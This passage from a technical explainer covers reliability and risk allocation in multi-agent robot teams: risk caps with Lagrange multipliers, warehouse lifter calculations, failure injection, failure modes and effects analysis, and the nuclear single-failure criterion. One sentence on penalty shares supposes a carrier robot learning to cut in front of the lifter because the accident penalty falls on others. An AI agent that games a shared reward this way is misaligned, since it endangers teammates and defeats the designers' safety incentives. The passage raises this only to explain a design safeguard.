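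All these figures assume independent trials, but real failures often cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed two years of California test reports from four companies on when self-driving cars dropped out of autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, and Pony AI's about three times as much. Waymo's rate seemed to be falling, but the trend was indistinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for this extra variation. As a rule of thumb, if the variance doubles, a designer needs twice as many trials for the same precision.

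### What each change costs

A designer who wants a different split can put a cap on each agent's risk beside the team's budget. The two aircraft that need $9/x$ and $1/y$ minutes and share a 0.1% risk show exactly what this costs. Their best split is 0.075 and 0.025, which takes 160 minutes. If no aircraft may take more than 0.06, the best remaining choice is 0.06 and 0.04:

$$\frac{9}{0.06}+\frac{1}{0.04}=150+25=175$$

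The cap costs 15 minutes, or 9%. Other caps cost these amounts:

| Cap on each aircraft's risk | Split | Total minutes | Effective number of bearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.075, 0.025 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 0.07% | 0.07, 0.03 | 162 | 1.7 |
| 0.06% | 0.06, 0.04 | 175 | 1.9 |
| 0.05% | 0.05, 0.05 | 200 | 2.0 |

The first small shift of risk towards an even split hardly changes the total, because both aircraft gain equally from extra risk at the optimum. Each further shift adds more time. Tightening the cap from 0.06 to 0.05 adds 25 minutes and makes the split only slightly more even.

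In training, each cap gets its own Lagrange multiplier, as in the general model that Kushwaha and colleagues describe. With $c_i$ for agent $i$'s own accidents and $\mu_i$ for the price of exceeding its cap, the agent trains on

$$r-\lambda c-\mu_i c_i$$

These multipliers can diverge because each one responds to a different agent's accidents. SafeDiSTL allows the same addition. Zheng and colleagues keep the penalties for individual limits separate from the shared penalty, which they divide among the agents.

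A cap on average risk can still allow very risky shifts. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under several limits may have to choose at random between actions. Suppose the lifter's direct aisle carries a 0.8% risk per shift and a detour carries 0.2%. Under an average cap of 0.4%, the lifter can take the direct aisle on a third of its shifts and the detour on the rest, but each shift in the direct aisle still carries the full 0.8% risk.

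Any estimate of an agent's criticality should include how long an accident would put it out of service. In the warehouse, suppose a cap of 0.3% halves the lifter's exposure but makes it drive more slowly, which reduces output by 8 orders per shift. If an accident affected only the shift in which it happened, it would lose 320 orders. The cap would then save about one order per shift on average, which is less than the 8 lost to slower driving. But if a damaged lifter takes 20 shifts to repair, each accident loses 6,400 orders, and the cap saves an average of 19 orders for every shift the lifter works.

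The alternative is a trained reserve, such as a carrier with a lifting attachment that is slower than the lifter. Suppose this reduces the share of orders lost during repairs from 80% to 35%, including failed takeovers, and that practice with the attachment means 3 fewer orders per shift.

| Change | Orders lost to lifter accidents, per shift worked | Orders given up for the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
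| None | 38.4 | 0 | 38.4 |
| Cap of 0.3% | 19.2 | 8 | 27.2 |
| Trained reserve | 16.8 | 3 | 19.8 |
| Both | 8.4 | 11 | 19.4 |

The cap saves 11 orders per shift on its own but less than half an order once the team has a reserve, so a designer should evaluate each change with the others already in place. The cap might still be worthwhile if the lifter is expensive to repair or works near people, because the reserve doesn't prevent accidents.

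A minimum penalty share limits how unevenly the algorithm divides the penalty, but not how unevenly it divides the exposure. Cao and colleagues suggest a small positive minimum, so that every agent keeps some reason to avoid shared danger. Without one, a carrier might learn to cut in front of the lifter because the penalty for the resulting accident falls on others. In their two-agent game with one agent's reward counted three times, the best shares were 1/4 and 3/4, so a minimum of 1/4 or less would not reduce the weighted total reward. A minimum of 0.4 would lower it from −1.5 to −1.68.

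Rotation suits the carriers but not the lifter, because no other robot can take the lifter's turn until there is a reserve. Rotation gives each carrier practice in the risky role, but it also puts less experienced robots there. If the regular carrier at the loading door would have an accident on 0.4% of shifts and the other two on 0.6%, equal turns raise the average from 0.4% to 0.53%, though more practice might close that gap.

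Injecting failures in training takes extra computing time. If a robot is missing from a tenth of the episodes, training has to run 11% longer to give the full team the same amount of practice. Pan and colleagues list three kinds of fault to inject in tests: a crash, an omission such as a message that never arrives, and a wrong value. Since training with failures has helped some teams much more than others, the designer should hold back some faults for the final test. Otherwise the test may only show that the team has memorised the failures it practised.

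### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers use a standard method to find weak points on paper before they build anything. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) describes it for military equipment. The analyst defines the system and what counts as failure, diagrams how the parts depend on each other, and lists every way each part could fail. For each failure mode, the analyst works out the effect on the part, on the next level up and on the whole mission, and records how an operator would detect it, what would compensate for it and how to correct it. The analyst also assigns it one of four severity classes, from death or loss of the whole system down to unscheduled repairs.

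The final report has to list each remaining single point of failure and explain why the designer did not remove it. The warehouse's lifter would be on that list if the designer counted an 80% loss of orders as a system failure.

When data are available, the analyst also calculates a number for each failure mode:

$$C_m=\beta\,\alpha\,\lambda_p\,t$$

Here $\lambda_p$ is the part's failure rate, $t$ is the operating time, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the part's failures that take this form, and $\beta$ is the chance that such a failure makes the mission fail. (These symbols are unrelated to the beta-factor model and the Lagrange multiplier.) For the lifter, $\lambda_p t$ is 0.006 per shift. If half of its accidents are tip-overs and 80% of tip-overs make the team miss its main delivery, then $C_m$ is $0.8\times0.5\times0.006=0.0024$, or 24 missed deliveries in 10,000 shifts.

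The standard calls this a criticality number, but it combines a failure's frequency with its severity, so it corresponds to the expected loss in the warehouse table. The criticality that the removal test measures is closer to $\beta$.

By default, the analyst treats each failure as the only one in the system. The standard makes exceptions for failures that nobody would notice, backups already in use because something else has failed, and combinations of failures that could be severe. An analyst who considered the carriers only one at a time would rate each loss as minor and miss the effect of the sun.

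### The single-failure criterion

Nuclear regulation made the search for single points of failure a design requirement. The Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defined a single failure in its *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* as an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. A system meets the criterion if it can still perform its safety function after any one active component, such as a pump, fails while the passive components work, and after any one passive component fails while the active components work.

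The definition also counts several failures from one occurrence as a single failure. This matters for the carriers. They would pass a test that removed one robot at a time, but the sun disables all three in one occurrence, so they would fail the criterion. (Taken literally, the criterion covers safety functions, such as stopping when a person walks into an aisle. Applying it to orders is an analogy.)

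The same document's list of unresolved issues included systematic failures that strike redundant parts together. One of its rules requires a plant to have two physically independent power lines from the grid but allows them to run along the same strip of land, which shows how hard full separation can be.

The criterion is simple to check, but it ignores probability. It treats a part that fails once in a million years like one that fails every month, and it would accept a backup that often breaks down as long as the backup counts as working when the main part fails. The regulator completed an alternative set of rules for new reactors in March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). These rules drop the requirement. NRC's *Part 53* explains that the criterion doesn't explicitly consider how much a component matters to risk, and that the new framework relies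 instead on risk evaluations, defence in depth and performance monitoring. Under defence in depth, a design still can't rely exclusively on any one layer of protection, however robust, according to the copy of the regulations published by CustomsMobile.

A warehouse designer can combine both approaches by first running the removal test, which is an experimental version of the single-failure criterion. The designer can then multiply the result by exposure to find which weak points need money spent on them.

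### Where these methods fit learned agents poorly

The Department of Defense standard explicitly excludes software. It takes failure rates for electronic parts from a handbook, but no handbook gives the rate at which a trained network misreads low sun. A pump can fail in fairly few ways, while a learned policy can fail in any situation that differs from its training, and the designer may discover the failure mode only when it happens.

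The standard's checklist of typical failures is still useful for planning tests. It includes acting too early, failing to act on time, failing to stop and working only intermittently. For example, a carrier that keeps driving after the packing area has closed has failed to stop, whatever the cause inside its network.

Pan and colleagues adapt the analysis to AI by adding failure modes such as unsafe actions, facts lost as agents pass on summaries, and groups of agents that conform or deadlock. They list typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. Their list can't be complete either, so the designer has to update the worksheet as tests and accidents reveal new failure modes.

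Learned agents also react to each other's failures. When one pump stops, an engineer can usually assume that the others will keep pumping. But when the lifter stops, the carriers may crowd around it or wander off, as the healthy Marine did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. The designer therefore can't reliably work out the effect of a failure on paper and has to run the team without the robot.

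New training can also change an agent's behavior in situations it wasn't meant to affect. *New paper shares international principles for regulating AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, mentions dynamic retraining as a way for AI to improve quickly from experience. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from an earlier configuration may no longer hold after a change to the model, its instructions or its tools. They recommend treating each update a system makes to itself as a repair, giving it a version number and comparing failure rates before and after.

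The designer needs to run each version for about 3,900 shifts to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has doubled the lifter's exposure from 0.6% to 1.2%. The test should cover the whole team even if only the carriers' software has changed, because the lifter learned its routes to suit how the carriers used to drive.
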